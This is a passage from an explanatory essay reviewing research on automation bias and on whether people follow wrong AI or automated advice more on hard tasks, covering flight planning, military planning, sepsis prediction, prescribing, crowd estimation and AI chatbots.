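Newer models complete many tasks that earlier ones could not. Lee gives METR's estimates of the length of task each model can complete as about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. By the same account, the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

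A longer horizon does not by itself flatten the curve. The table below compares the illustrative model with a later one that has the same *b* and a horizon four times as long. METR's data roughly support the assumption that *b* stays the same, since the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends.

| Time the task takes a person | Success with a 16-hour horizon | Success with a 64-hour horizon |
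|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 91% | 97% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 91% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 76% |
| 64 hours | 24% | 50% |

The later model is more accurate at every task length, and on a one-hour task the failure rate falls from 9% to 3%. Its success rate still declines as tasks get harder, but it reaches each success rate on tasks four times as long.

OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern in real work. In March 2026 its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. By October they completed 35% of the longer tasks, a higher rate than they had achieved on the shorter ones in March. The gap between the two groups hardly changed, from 10 percentage points to 11.

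Progress can also favour hard tasks over easy ones. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, while its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. Similarly, most of GPT-4's gains years earlier were on the harder questions. A user who hears that a model can now do five-hour tasks may wrongly assume that it has become reliable on half-hour tasks.

People may also respond to better models by giving them harder work. Nobody used early language models for addition, because the models couldn't do it. People began to rely on them only when they could add well enough to be useful. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave agents as the models improved. In the table,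 someone who moves from one-hour to four-hour tasks when the better model arrives still gets a wrong result 9% of the time.

Some tasks, such as checking whether two drugs interact, do not become more complex as models improve. For these tasks, better models can make advice accurate enough that the remaining decline in accuracy on harder cases hardly matters, and a warning based on last year's model may be out of date. But where the outcome itself is uncertain, even the best possible model would make some errors.

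## Wrong advice on hard cases in aviation, medicine and consulting

Wrong advice does harm only if people act on it. Layton and colleagues studied what professionals do with wrong advice on a hard case by asking airline pilots to replan four flights with their flight planner. The researchers chose the weather for one flight so that the planner would suggest a poor route.

The planner made a poor suggestion because it was brittle, and in particular because it treated weather forecasts as certain. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) gives several reasons why systems fail outside the conditions their designers foresaw. Designers cannot think of every situation. They sometimes simplify the task on purpose, to save time or money or because the technology can't do better. They can also misjudge how their system will behave, or make mistakes when they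 build it.

The usual protection against brittleness is to leave the final decision to a person, who should notice bad advice. The experiment with the pilots tested how well that works.

### Four flights and three versions of the planner

Thirty pilots from eight major airlines took part, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the program. In the drawing version, pilots built every route themselves by clicking points on the map. The search version could also find the shortest route within limits the pilot set on turbulence and rain. The automatic version had both tools and showed a suggested route as soon as the case began. Pilots spent about half of the three-hour session learning to use their version, then replanned the same four flights in the same order while thinking aloud.

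The table gives the number of pilots, out of ten with each version, who chose the route or direction that the program favoured.

| Flight | What the program favoured | Drawing | Search | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | A path close to the northern edge of a storm (reasonable) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | North of a storm (better than south) | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | East, between two severe storms (poor) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
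| Albuquerque to New Orleans | North of a storm (acceptable) | 5 | 5 | 7 |

On the Oakland flight, the pilots who had no suggestions did worse. Four of them went south, where the storm looked smaller, and met headwinds that added about eight minutes to the flight and 3% to fuel use. Three pilots with the drawing version never opened the wind display.

The San Antonio flight was the hard case. Thunderstorms covered a wide area and changed unpredictably, and some rose 10,000 feet above the aircraft's maximum altitude. When the program searched for a route with no turbulence or rain, it found one to the east that ran between two severe storms. It counted this route as clear because the forecast showed the gap staying open, but summer storms in Texas can grow quickly and might have closed it. A route to the west was better, despite some moderate turbulence near the end.

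Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route, compared with one of the ten who drew their own. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe this as one design causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but the difference is only three pilots. If five of these 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route with either version, chance would split them at least this unevenly between the two groups about 30% of the time. The San Antonio result is therefore weak evidence by itself.

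The Portland result is much stronger. Nine of the ten pilots using each of the more automated versions took the program's exact path. Of the ten who drew their own paths, two took that same path and six chose one further from the storm. Both paths were reasonable, so nobody made a serious mistake, but the suggestion clearly affected which one the pilots chose.

### How an early suggestion changed the pilots' thinking

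On the Portland flight, pilots who drew their own route reached a point north of the storm where they had to decide whether to keep going east or turn towards the destination. They enlarged that part of the map and saw that the shorter leg passed close to where the storm was forecast to be. They began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and most left more room between their route and the storm.

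Most pilots with the other two versions never faced that decision. They looked at the route on a map of the whole country, saw that it avoided the storm and accepted it. Of these 20 pilots, 18 did not look closely at the point where the route turned. Yet they opened the radar and weather displays about as often as the pilots who drew their own routes. The suggestion affected the questions they used the weather data to answer more than it affected which data they looked at.

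On the San Antonio flight, the automatic version gave pilots a poor suggestion unasked. Nine of the ten pilots with this version worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who drew their own routes and three of those who had the search version. Four of the ten still accepted the suggestion.

Layton and colleagues found the reason in what the pilots said as they worked. Several noticed the suggested eastern route, worked out a western one, and rejected the western one only because of moderate turbulence near its end. They saw no other good option, so they went back to the eastern route without considering how uncertain the forecast around it was. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

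These pilots relied too much on the program, but they also searched for alternatives and checked them, so automation bias does not adequately describe what they did. They mistakenly applied a stricter test to their own alternative than to the program's suggestion. Telling them to consider another route would not have helped, because they already had.

Pilots who drew their own routes sometimes chose badly too. The one pilot who chose the eastern route without a suggestion avoided the nearest storm at each point and never compared the two directions as a whole. He too later said the western route was better. Another pilot drew a route east around the entire storm system that used 24% more fuel than the western route. Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between the pilots' performance and their flying experience.

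Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and revise flights from the ground. Smith's later paper, which covers both groups, concludes that a recommendation shown while people are still working out the problem for themselves affects how they assess the situation as well as how they judge the alternatives. A poor recommendation can strongly push them towards a poor decision.

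The order of the flights may have made the poor suggestion more persuasive. Every pilot planned the San Antonio flight third, and those with the automatic version had by then seen two good suggestions. Someone who uses a brittle system at work is in a similar position, since the system has usually been right before it fails. But because the experiment used only one order, it can't separate the effect of the poor suggestion from the effect of trust built by the earlier ones.

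### A brittle adviser in military planning

In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested whether brittle advice would do similar damage in another field. The Weasel program lists the ways an enemy might position its units, given the terrain, the available intelligence and rules about how the enemy behaves. It is useful because even expert planners overlook possibilities when they must keep many constraints in mind.

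Eighteen people with 1 to 21 years of military experience each worked on three scenarios. Hayes and colleagues designed one to be hard, with many possible arrangements to find, and another to be easy. In the third, Weasel's list left out the arrangements in which the enemy protects every approach. Two evaluators with army experience scored each list of arrangements from 1 to 10, and their scores agreed closely.

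Weasel improved people's lists overall, mainly for those with less than six years' experience. The five experts showed no significant change. On the scenario where Weasel's own list was incomplete and scored very poorly, people did about as well on average with its help as without it, whereas some of the pilots did worse when the advice was bad.

Some of them copied the omission, but the paper gives the number first as three of the 18 and later as five, including three experts. Only one person made the same mistake when working without Weasel. The experts' mistakes agree with the finding from the pilots that experience does not reliably protect people from bad advice.

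Hayes and colleagues suggest that the kind of error explains the difference between the two experiments. An incomplete list still contains useful items, and a military planner can add what is missing. A pilot has to choose one route, and accepting a bad one means accepting all of its risk. A patient whose chatbot fails to mention a serious illness is much less able than a planner to supply the missing information.

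The experiment also separates difficulty from brittleness, which the San Antonio flight does not. The scenario that Hayes and colleagues designed to be hard had many combinations to work through, a task Weasel does well. Weasel failed on another scenario, where its rules left something out. A person who became suspicious of Weasel only when a problem had many possible answers would have doubted its advice in the first scenario but not the second.

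According to Hayes and colleagues, the flight-planning research found that poor suggestions affected people less if they explored the problem first. Their own results did not support this. Of the five people they say copied Weasel's omission, four had written their own list before seeing Weasel's. But five people are too few to settle the question, and two of the three procedures in the experiment asked people to work alone first, so most of the copying would probably have happened in those two even if the order made no difference.

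### Sepsis predictions before and after doctors act

In medicine, automated advice can look accurate because much of it comes after the hard part is over. One example is software that tries to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals use it because sepsis contributes to about one in three US hospital deaths and early treatment saves lives.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues studied the Epic sepsis model, one of the most widely used of these programs. Every 20 minutes, the model uses a patient's electronic record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. At the University of Michigan's hospital, where the study took place, a score of 6 or more triggers an alert.

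Researchers usually test a sepsis prediction model on the predictions it makes before the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. But doctors often act sooner than that. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. The model takes antibiotics into account, so its score rises and an alert appears at 2:20. The patient meets the formal definition at 3:00. The usual test counts this alert as a success because it came 40 minutes before the official onset, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

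Kamran and colleagues found that in 85% of the hospital stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis) before the patient met the definition. Doctors may want to act much earlier than the official onset. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met a standard definition.

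The evaluation covered 77,582 hospital stays between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. Kamran and colleagues took the model's highest score for each stay, then repeated the calculation twice, each time leaving out more of the later predictions. They measured accuracy mainly by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen stay with sepsis than to one without. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing.

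| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The strong result in the top row includes predictions made after the patient already had sepsis. The middle row shows the usual test, in which many of the model's successes came after clinicians had started to act. The bottom row covers the period when an alert could have given clinicians new information. In that period, the model did no better than guessing and missed four in five cases. A flagged patient was no more likely to develop sepsis than a patient picked at random, and about 5% of all the stays involved sepsis.

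A hospital that bought the model because of the 0.87 would therefore badly overestimate how much it helps with undetected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when clinicians used the model. False alarms can also lead clinicians to give antibiotics to patients who don't need them.

### How much of the fall is due to difficulty

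The model may have done worse early on because it depended on clues from clinicians' decisions, or because there was less information about the early cases, which made them harder to predict. A typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when treatment first seemed to begin, and 79 by the time they met the definition of sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by building their own simple model. It used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic details and information from past visits, but not clinicians' orders. When they left out predictions made after treatment seemed to begin, the simple model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

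A model that could not learn from doctors' orders still lost 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. This suggests that much of the Epic model's decline came from early cases being harder to predict, and that its dependence on clinicians' decisions added to the decline. The split is rough because the models also differed in other ways. When the researchers compared patients with similar amounts of data, the Epic model still did worse before treatment than before the formal onset, though the gap was smaller for patients with more data.

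The results for individual orders are consistent with this. Using only predictions made before a blood culture reduced the Epic model's AUROC to 0.53, while using only those made before fluids left it at 0.61. Doctors may order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, which would make a culture a particularly informative clue. But doctors also tended to order diagnostic tests earlier than treatments, so the model had less information at that point.

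Using each patient's highest score may also exaggerate the differences. Lichtner distinguishes this method from testing a single prediction at a fixed time before onset and from testing predictions continuously. A longer stay gives the model more chances to produce a high score. Half of the patients with sepsis met the definition within five hours, enough time for about 15 scores, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours, enough for more than 250. If the test counts the whole of the longer stay, the model is at a disadvantage on early sepsis. In the top row of the table, the model has an advantage instead, because patients with sepsis stayed in hospital about three times as long as the others. The same problem affected the simpler model, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between the two.

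The study is also limited as evidence about hard cases in general because it covers one hospital and two models, and because an order for a blood test is only an indirect sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. "Hard" here means early, and an early case isn't necessarily hard for doctors. In most of these cases the clinicians acted before the patient met the definition of sepsis, so the results don't show how well the model would do on patients whose sepsis they would otherwise have missed.

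A test of a chatbot's medical advice can have a similar flaw. If a written case mentions that a doctor ordered a brain scan, the case reveals what the doctor was worried about. Someone at home with a headache can't give the chatbot that information. A test of how reliable the chatbot is for that person should include only what a patient would know before seeing a doctor. To find out whether the chatbot's errors are concentrated in hard cases, researchers would also need to classify the cases by difficulty before looking at its answers.

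### Consulting and the problem of choosing tasks the adviser fails

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran a field experiment in consulting that included a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's ability. Layton and colleagues similarly selected the San Antonio flight because the planner's suggestion was poor. Selecting tasks this way is useful for studying how people respond to wrong advice, because it ensures that they receive some. But it cannot show that the advice was wrong because the task was hard.

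The experiment also can't show how often people would act on wrong advice at work. It used a task that the adviser fails, which sets the reliability *r* to zero in the earlier formula for followed errors, (1 − *r*) × *f*. It therefore measures only *f*, the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. On the San Antonio flight, *f* was 40% for pilots with the automatic version. Suppose pilots always followed poor suggestions at this rate. They would then follow a poor suggestion on 2% of flights if the planner made one on 5% of flights, and on 16% if it made one on 40%.

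Even the 40% is not all due to the advice, because one in ten pilots chose the same route without a suggestion. A similar comparison is essential in consulting, because some consultants would get a difficult business problem wrong on their own. The effect of the advice is the difference in error rate between consultants who had it and those who didn't.

The flight-planning experiment gives more reason to blame difficulty for the wrong advice than its design alone would suggest. On the Portland flight, treating the forecast as certain did little harm, because the storm was hardly moving and there was plenty of room to the north. The same simplification was dangerous on the San Antonio flight because the situation was more uncertain. The storms were changing, and the route went through a narrow gap between them. This plausibly explains how difficulty makes a brittle system fail, but the explanation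 rests on a single flight.

A task chosen because a language model gets it wrong might still be easy for consultants. If so, a consultant who checked the model's work only on problems they found hard would miss the error.

The result of the consulting experiment also depends on a model that is now obsolete. A current model might solve the same task, and repeating the experiment would then measure whether consultants follow good advice. Researchers could choose a new task that the current model fails, but such a task can be found as long as models make any mistakes at all. A series of these experiments could therefore keep finding that advice makes people less accurate, even while the mistakes were becoming rare.

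Kamran and colleagues avoided this problem by including almost every adult hospital stay over more than two years, rather than choosing patients on whom the model had failed. They then compared the model's accuracy at different points. A consulting firm could do something similar by asking experienced staff to rate the difficulty of many past projects, then testing a model on all of them. The firm would learn how often the advice is wrong on easy and hard projects, and could then give consultants a fair sample of both.

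## Whether people lean on advice more when a task is hard

The pilots who accepted the poor route to San Antonio faced a hard decision, but Layton and colleagues never gave anyone poor advice on an easy one. Testing the second premise, that people follow advice more on harder tasks, requires comparing hard tasks with easy ones. Psychologists have often done this by asking people for simple numerical estimates and letting them revise their answers after seeing an adviser's.

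### Weight on advice

The usual measure in these experiments is weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the whole distance:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a photograph shows 200 people, learns that an adviser says 300, and settles on 250, they have moved 50 of a possible 100, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if they had kept their first guess and 1 if they had adopted the advice. The measure becomes erratic when the first guess is close to the advice. Someone who guesses 298, hears 300 and settles on 305 gets a weight of 3.5, so researchers often exclude extreme values.

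Giving advice more weight on a hard task can be sensible. If the person and the adviser make independent errors and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is

*w* = *s*_p² / (*s*_p² + *s*_a²)

where *s*_p and *s*_a are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the person's and the adviser's errors. Suppose both are typically wrong by 5 kg when they guess someone's weight from a photograph. The best weight on advice is then 0.5. If a blurred photograph doubles both errors to 10 kg, it is still 0.5. If the blur doubles only the person's error, it rises to 0.8. People should therefore lean on advice more when difficulty affects them more than it affects the adviser.

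In *Effects of task difficulty on use of advice*, Gino and Moore (2007) reported that people leaned on advice more when a task was hard. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs, and the advice was another participant's guess. They relied on it too much when the task was difficult and too little when it was easy, whether it appeared automatically or they had to ask for it.

It is now unclear whether this result is reliable. Many Co-Authors is a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors explain where the data in their joint papers came from. On its page *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice*, Moore wrote in 2024 that a replication had failed to confirm the findings. He believes that Gino collected and analysed the data, and he never had access to the raw data. He is unsure whether the paper's claims are true.

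### Counting people in a crowd

Better evidence comes from three online experiments in which about 1,500 people estimated the size of crowds in photographs. The researchers published their hypotheses before collecting the data. Each easy picture was an enlarged quarter of a hard one, so the two differed mainly in how many people they showed. The researchers told participants that the advice came either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 other people, but the suggested estimate was the same in both cases.

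In the first experiment, the advice was always correct, and participants gave it about 0.15 more weight on hard pictures than on easy ones. The increase was about 0.04 larger for those who thought the advice came from an algorithm. This difference was almost the same size in the other two experiments, including one in which half of the advice was twice the true number. Because the difference is small compared with the overall increase, most of the effect seems to come from people being more open to any advice on hard pictures.

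The distance between the first guess and the advice is unlikely to explain why people gave advice more weight on hard pictures. People's first guesses are probably further from the right answer on hard pictures, and so further from correct advice. But *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* cites earlier research reporting that people give advice less weight the further it lies from their own estimate. If so, distance would have reduced the weight on hard pictures.

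Lower confidence could explain part of the rise. Participants were slower, less accurate and less confident in their first guesses on hard pictures. In an analysis that controlled for confidence, accuracy and several other factors, the rise in weight was 0.08 instead of 0.15. Because the analysis controlled for all of these at once, it doesn't show how much of the difference was due to confidence alone.

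In these experiments, someone unsure whether to believe an adviser could move halfway towards its estimate. Some decisions don't allow that kind of compromise, such as a pilot's choice between two routes.

### Planning trips

Salimzadeh (2024), in *Living in the Age of AI*, tested the premise by asking 258 people to choose the one route that kept travel time and cost lowest. Each person had four, eight or twelve features to consider, such as traffic and weather. About half planned a trip for the same day with exact figures. The rest planned one for two weeks later, with ranges and probabilities in place of some of the figures.

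Each participant planned three trips. For each one, they chose a route, saw an AI system's suggestion and then made a final choice. One of the three suggestions, picked at random, was wrong. A correct answer earned a bonus of £0.20.

| | 4 features | 8 features | 12 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the advice after first disagreeing | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| Final choice agreed with the advice | 62% | 54% | 55% |
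| Final choice was correct | 79% | 58% | 61% |

The first row supports the premise, since the rate of switching nearly doubled between the simplest and the most complex trips. But in the second row, people's final choices agreed with the advice no more often on complex trips, and the small differences between the groups were not statistically significant. People working on complex trips apparently disagreed with the system more often at first, then changed their minds more often.

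Salimzadeh also divided the cases by whether the person's first answer or the advice was right. When only the advice was right, people took it 22% of the time on the simplest trips and 43% on the most complex. When only their own first answer was right, they kept it 64% of the time on the simplest trips and 38% on the most complex.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the table. Taken literally, they mean that on the most complex trips people abandoned a right answer for a wrong one 62% of the time, yet the overall rate of switching was only 34%. One possible explanation is that participants who had no right answer to abandon scored zero. Each participant saw only one wrong suggestion, and many may have been wrong about that trip from the start. If they scored zero, the fall from 64% to 38% would partly reflect worse first choices, and people would have given up right answers less than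 62% of the time.

Uncertainty had a similar effect to complexity. People planning trips two weeks away switched to the advice more often than people planning same-day trips (31% compared with 22%), but their final choices agreed with it less often (54% compared with 60%). Among people with twelve features to consider, those planning the uncertain trips more often ended up with the right answer after initially disagreeing with the advice, although Salimzadeh had expected people to use advice worst on trips that were both complex and uncertain.

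Neither complexity nor uncertainty affected how much people said they trusted the system. Salimzadeh suggests that people switched more because they had less confidence in their own judgement, but the experiment did not measure their confidence in each choice. People may also have switched to save effort. On the most complex trips, they tended to make their final choice within about 20 seconds of seeing the advice.

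### Prescribing medicines

The clearest evidence against the idea that people lean on advice more when a task is hard comes from medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. The simple cases had six pieces of information, including three medicines to prescribe, while the complex cases had 17, including eight medicines. In every case, one medicine was unsafe for the patient, and the student was supposed to leave it out.

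The students had no alerts for some patients and correct alerts for others. For the rest, the system missed the unsafe medicine and gave a false alert about a safe one. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check each one against the program's built-in drug reference.

| | Simple cases | Complex cases |
|---|---|---|
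| Missed the unsafe medicine, with no alert system | 46% | 48% |
| Missed it when the system failed to warn them | 79% | 75% |
| Left out the safe medicine, with no alert system | 3% | 13% |
| Left it out after a false alert | 69% | 64% |

Wrong advice led to many more errors at both levels of complexity. Students missed the unsafe medicine in about half of the cases when they had no alert system, and in more than three-quarters when the system failed to flag it. False alerts led most students to withhold a medicine that the patient needed. Both kinds of error were slightly less common in the complex cases, but neither difference was statistically significant.

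Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that their complex cases may not have been complex enough. Students without alerts missed almost the same share of unsafe medicines in the complex cases as in the simpler ones, so the extra information had barely made the errors harder to find. The experiment is good evidence that adding information does not by itself make people follow advice more, but it is weak evidence about cases that are actually harder.

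They also cite an experiment by Goddard and colleagues that avoids this problem. General practitioners decided what to prescribe in cases that a panel of practitioners had sorted by difficulty. Without advice, the doctors did worse on the difficult cases than on the medium ones, yet difficulty had no effect on how often they followed wrong advice. This is stronger evidence against the premise, because the harder cases were harder for the doctors themselves.

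Interruptions didn't make the students more likely to follow wrong advice either. In some of the simple cases, the program stopped them while they were reading about a drug and made them calculate a dose. Lyell and colleagues suggest that half-finished orders on the screen helped the students pick up where they had left off, which people can't always do on a busy ward.

A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in some single tasks, though not all. Many researchers had thought it occurs only when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera suggested that the bias may depend on how complex it is to verify that the automated system is working correctly. On this view, doing several tasks at once is risky because their demands add up.

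This idea could explain the result for false alerts. To check an alert, a student only had to look up the medicine it named, which takes about the same effort whether the patient needs three medicines or eight. The idea fits less well with the result for missing alerts. Without an alert, a student had to search for the unsafe medicine, which takes longer with eight medicines than with three, yet students missed it no more often in the complex cases. Perhaps few of them searched thoroughly in either kind of case, since even with three medicines and no alert system they missed almost half of the errors.

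An earlier experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, which Lyell and colleagues also discuss, did find an effect of complexity. People supervised an automated system through a display. The simpler version had gauges with the danger zones marked, while the more complex one showed only numbers, so people had to remember the dangerous values for four types of reading. They monitored the system less well in the complex version. The added complexity made checking itself harder, so this result fits what the review's explanation would predict.

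### Whether mistakes on easy tasks put people off

People also learn from an adviser's record, so a chatbot's failure at something simple might make users wary of relying on it for harder work. Earlier research gave some reason to expect this. Papenmeier and colleagues found in 2022 that people thought a program was less accurate when it made mistakes on tasks described as easy than on tasks described as difficult or impossible. Raux and Dreyfuss reported a similar result in 2025.

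Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether an AI tool's errors on easy or hard tasks change how much people rely on it. In the experiment, 577 US adults watched a tool try to draw ten diagrams, each with three to seven connected points. The tool got one, three or five diagrams wrong, depending on the group, and the errors were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

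Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. The program drew a random price for each diagram. Anyone who bid at least that much paid the random price, wrote the instructions for the tool and received $0.50 if it succeeded. The bid affected whether they could use the tool but not the price they paid, so they did best by bidding what using the tool was worth to them. For someone who expected it to succeed 60% of the time, that would be about $0.30.

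People who had seen more errors bid only slightly less. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who assumed the tool would keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen would have bid about $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five. Participants had reason to bid less than this, since they had to write the instructions themselves, but their bids also fell less between one error and five, by $0.06 rather than about $0.20.

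People bid an average of $0.23 after seeing errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after seeing errors on hard ones, which is not a significant difference. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect, perhaps as large as the effect of seeing two more errors. People who rarely read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs a separate test.

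The new result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, which measured how accurate people thought a program was. Anthis and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked participants before and after the experiment how useful they expected AI to be. The two groups' expectations differed significantly, but their bids did not. A surprising mistake may lower someone's opinion of a tool without making them much less willing to use it.

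This experiment compared people's reactions to past errors, so it is only indirect evidence about the premise. It suggests that seeing an adviser make silly mistakes won't reliably make users cautious when they later ask it something hard.

### Giving up "I don't know"

People who find a question hard can also decline to answer it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how AI advice affects this choice. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong.

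In one of the experiments, people without access to AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask it declined only 3%. Across all the groups with no money at stake in which the researchers scored accuracy, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. The advice must therefore have replaced some right answers, as well as supplying answers where people would otherwise have said they didn't know.

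Money had a limited effect. In another experiment, some participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The program reminded them of this before every question. The share of wrong answers below is 100% minus the other two columns.

| | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
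| AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With money at stake, people asked the AI for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right. They could have avoided any loss by declining every question, but they still lost an average of about $0.36 over the six questions, compared with $0.03 for people who had no AI.

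The result was much the same when the advice appeared automatically, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to seek help. With no money at stake, people declined to answer 35% of questions without AI and 1% with it.

These experiments do not show that people follow advice more on hard questions than on easy ones, because all six questions were hard. The researchers also chose an adviser that was nearly always wrong, so the fall in accuracy can't be taken as typical of AI advice. They report that newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often got the same questions right, except for the hardest one. A participant advised by one of those models might have been wise to stop saying "I don't know". The experiments did not test whether people would stop saying it as readily if the adviser were usually right.

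The experiments show that advice can hide a task's difficulty from the person who receives it. In one of them, participants without AI rated their confidence in their answers at 30 out of 100 on average, so they seem to have realised how little they knew. With AI, the average was 76. Once participants had a plausible answer to give, they largely lost the doubt that might have led them to check it or leave the question alone.

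### Complexity, felt difficulty and self-confidence

The number of parts in a task is a poor predictor of how much people will rely on advice. People switched to the advice more often when trips were complex, but students did not make more errors by following the system when prescribing cases were complex. This is probably because the extra features made the trips much harder to plan, while the extra information in the prescribing cases hardly affected how often students found the unsafe medicine.

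How hard a task feels is a better candidate explanation. It would explain both results, and it agrees with Parkes's finding about decision aids. The main difficulty for this explanation is that the doctors in the study by Goddard and colleagues did worse on the difficult cases without following more wrong advice. They may not have noticed that those cases were harder for them. Professionals might also hold to their own judgement more than online participants estimating the size of crowds do.

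Low self-confidence is closely related to felt difficulty but distinct from it. A person can find a question hard and still be fairly sure of their answer, or find it easy and doubt their ability. None of these experiments separates the two. Researchers could separate them by giving everyone the same tasks and telling a random half that they had done badly in a practice round. If that half then followed the advice more, the cause would have to be their confidence, because the tasks would be identical.

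The second premise is therefore plausible for tasks that feel hard. The best support comes from estimates of crowds, where people could move part of the way towards the advice. The premise is weak for tasks that are merely complex. It also does not cover hard cases that people fail to recognise, such as a rare disease that looks like a common one, because these cases do not feel hard.

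## Whether people can catch wrong advice on a hard task

People who already know the answer can catch wrong advice by comparing the two, but everyone else has to check the advice in some other way, which is difficult on many hard tasks. The third premise, that people catch fewer of an adviser's errors on harder tasks, therefore depends on whether they can check an answer they could not have worked out themselves.

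In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. Before seeing each answer, they said whether they could solve the problem themselves.

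Some participants saw only the model's answer. When they said they already knew the solution, they judged 80% of answers correctly. When they thought they could solve the problem given more time, they judged 47% correctly, the same as when they said they couldn't solve it. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. People who said they knew the solution may have been better at judging answers in general, so knowledge of the particular problem may not explain the whole difference.

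Some answers are much easier to check than to find:

| Task | Finding the answer | Checking a suggested answer |
|---|---|---|
| The way out of a maze | Exploring many paths and dead ends | Following one marked path |
| A medicine that is unsafe for a patient | Looking up every medicine on the list | Looking up the one that an alert names |
| The fastest trip within a budget | Comparing every combination of journeys | Adding up the fares, which shows that the trip is affordable but not that it is the fastest |
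| A diagnosis from a scan | Reading the scan | Reading the scan again |

Someone who found a task too hard will probably also find the advice too hard to check if checking it means redoing the task, as with the scan.

### Guessing professions from biographies

In the biography experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people could check an answer only by doing the task themselves. The 200 participants read biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. They classified nine biographies alone, then 19 more with suggestions from a simple program based on the words in the text. Five of the 19 suggestions were wrong. For 97 participants, the program also highlighted the words that counted most for and against its suggestion. Nobody learned how accurate the program was or whether their own answers were right.

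People agreed with wrong suggestions much more often on harder biographies. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of agreeing would be 581 times higher at a difficulty score of 1 than at 0. The experiment covered scores from 0.1 to 0.66, and over that range the odds rise about 35-fold, enough to raise agreement from, say, 5% to 65%.

More people would have chosen the program's wrong answer on hard biographies even without the advice, so the advice caused only part of this increase. Zhang and colleagues could account for this because participants had classified some of the same biographies without help. At every level of difficulty, people chose the program's wrong answer more often when they saw it. The researchers did not test whether this effect was larger on hard biographies than on easy ones.

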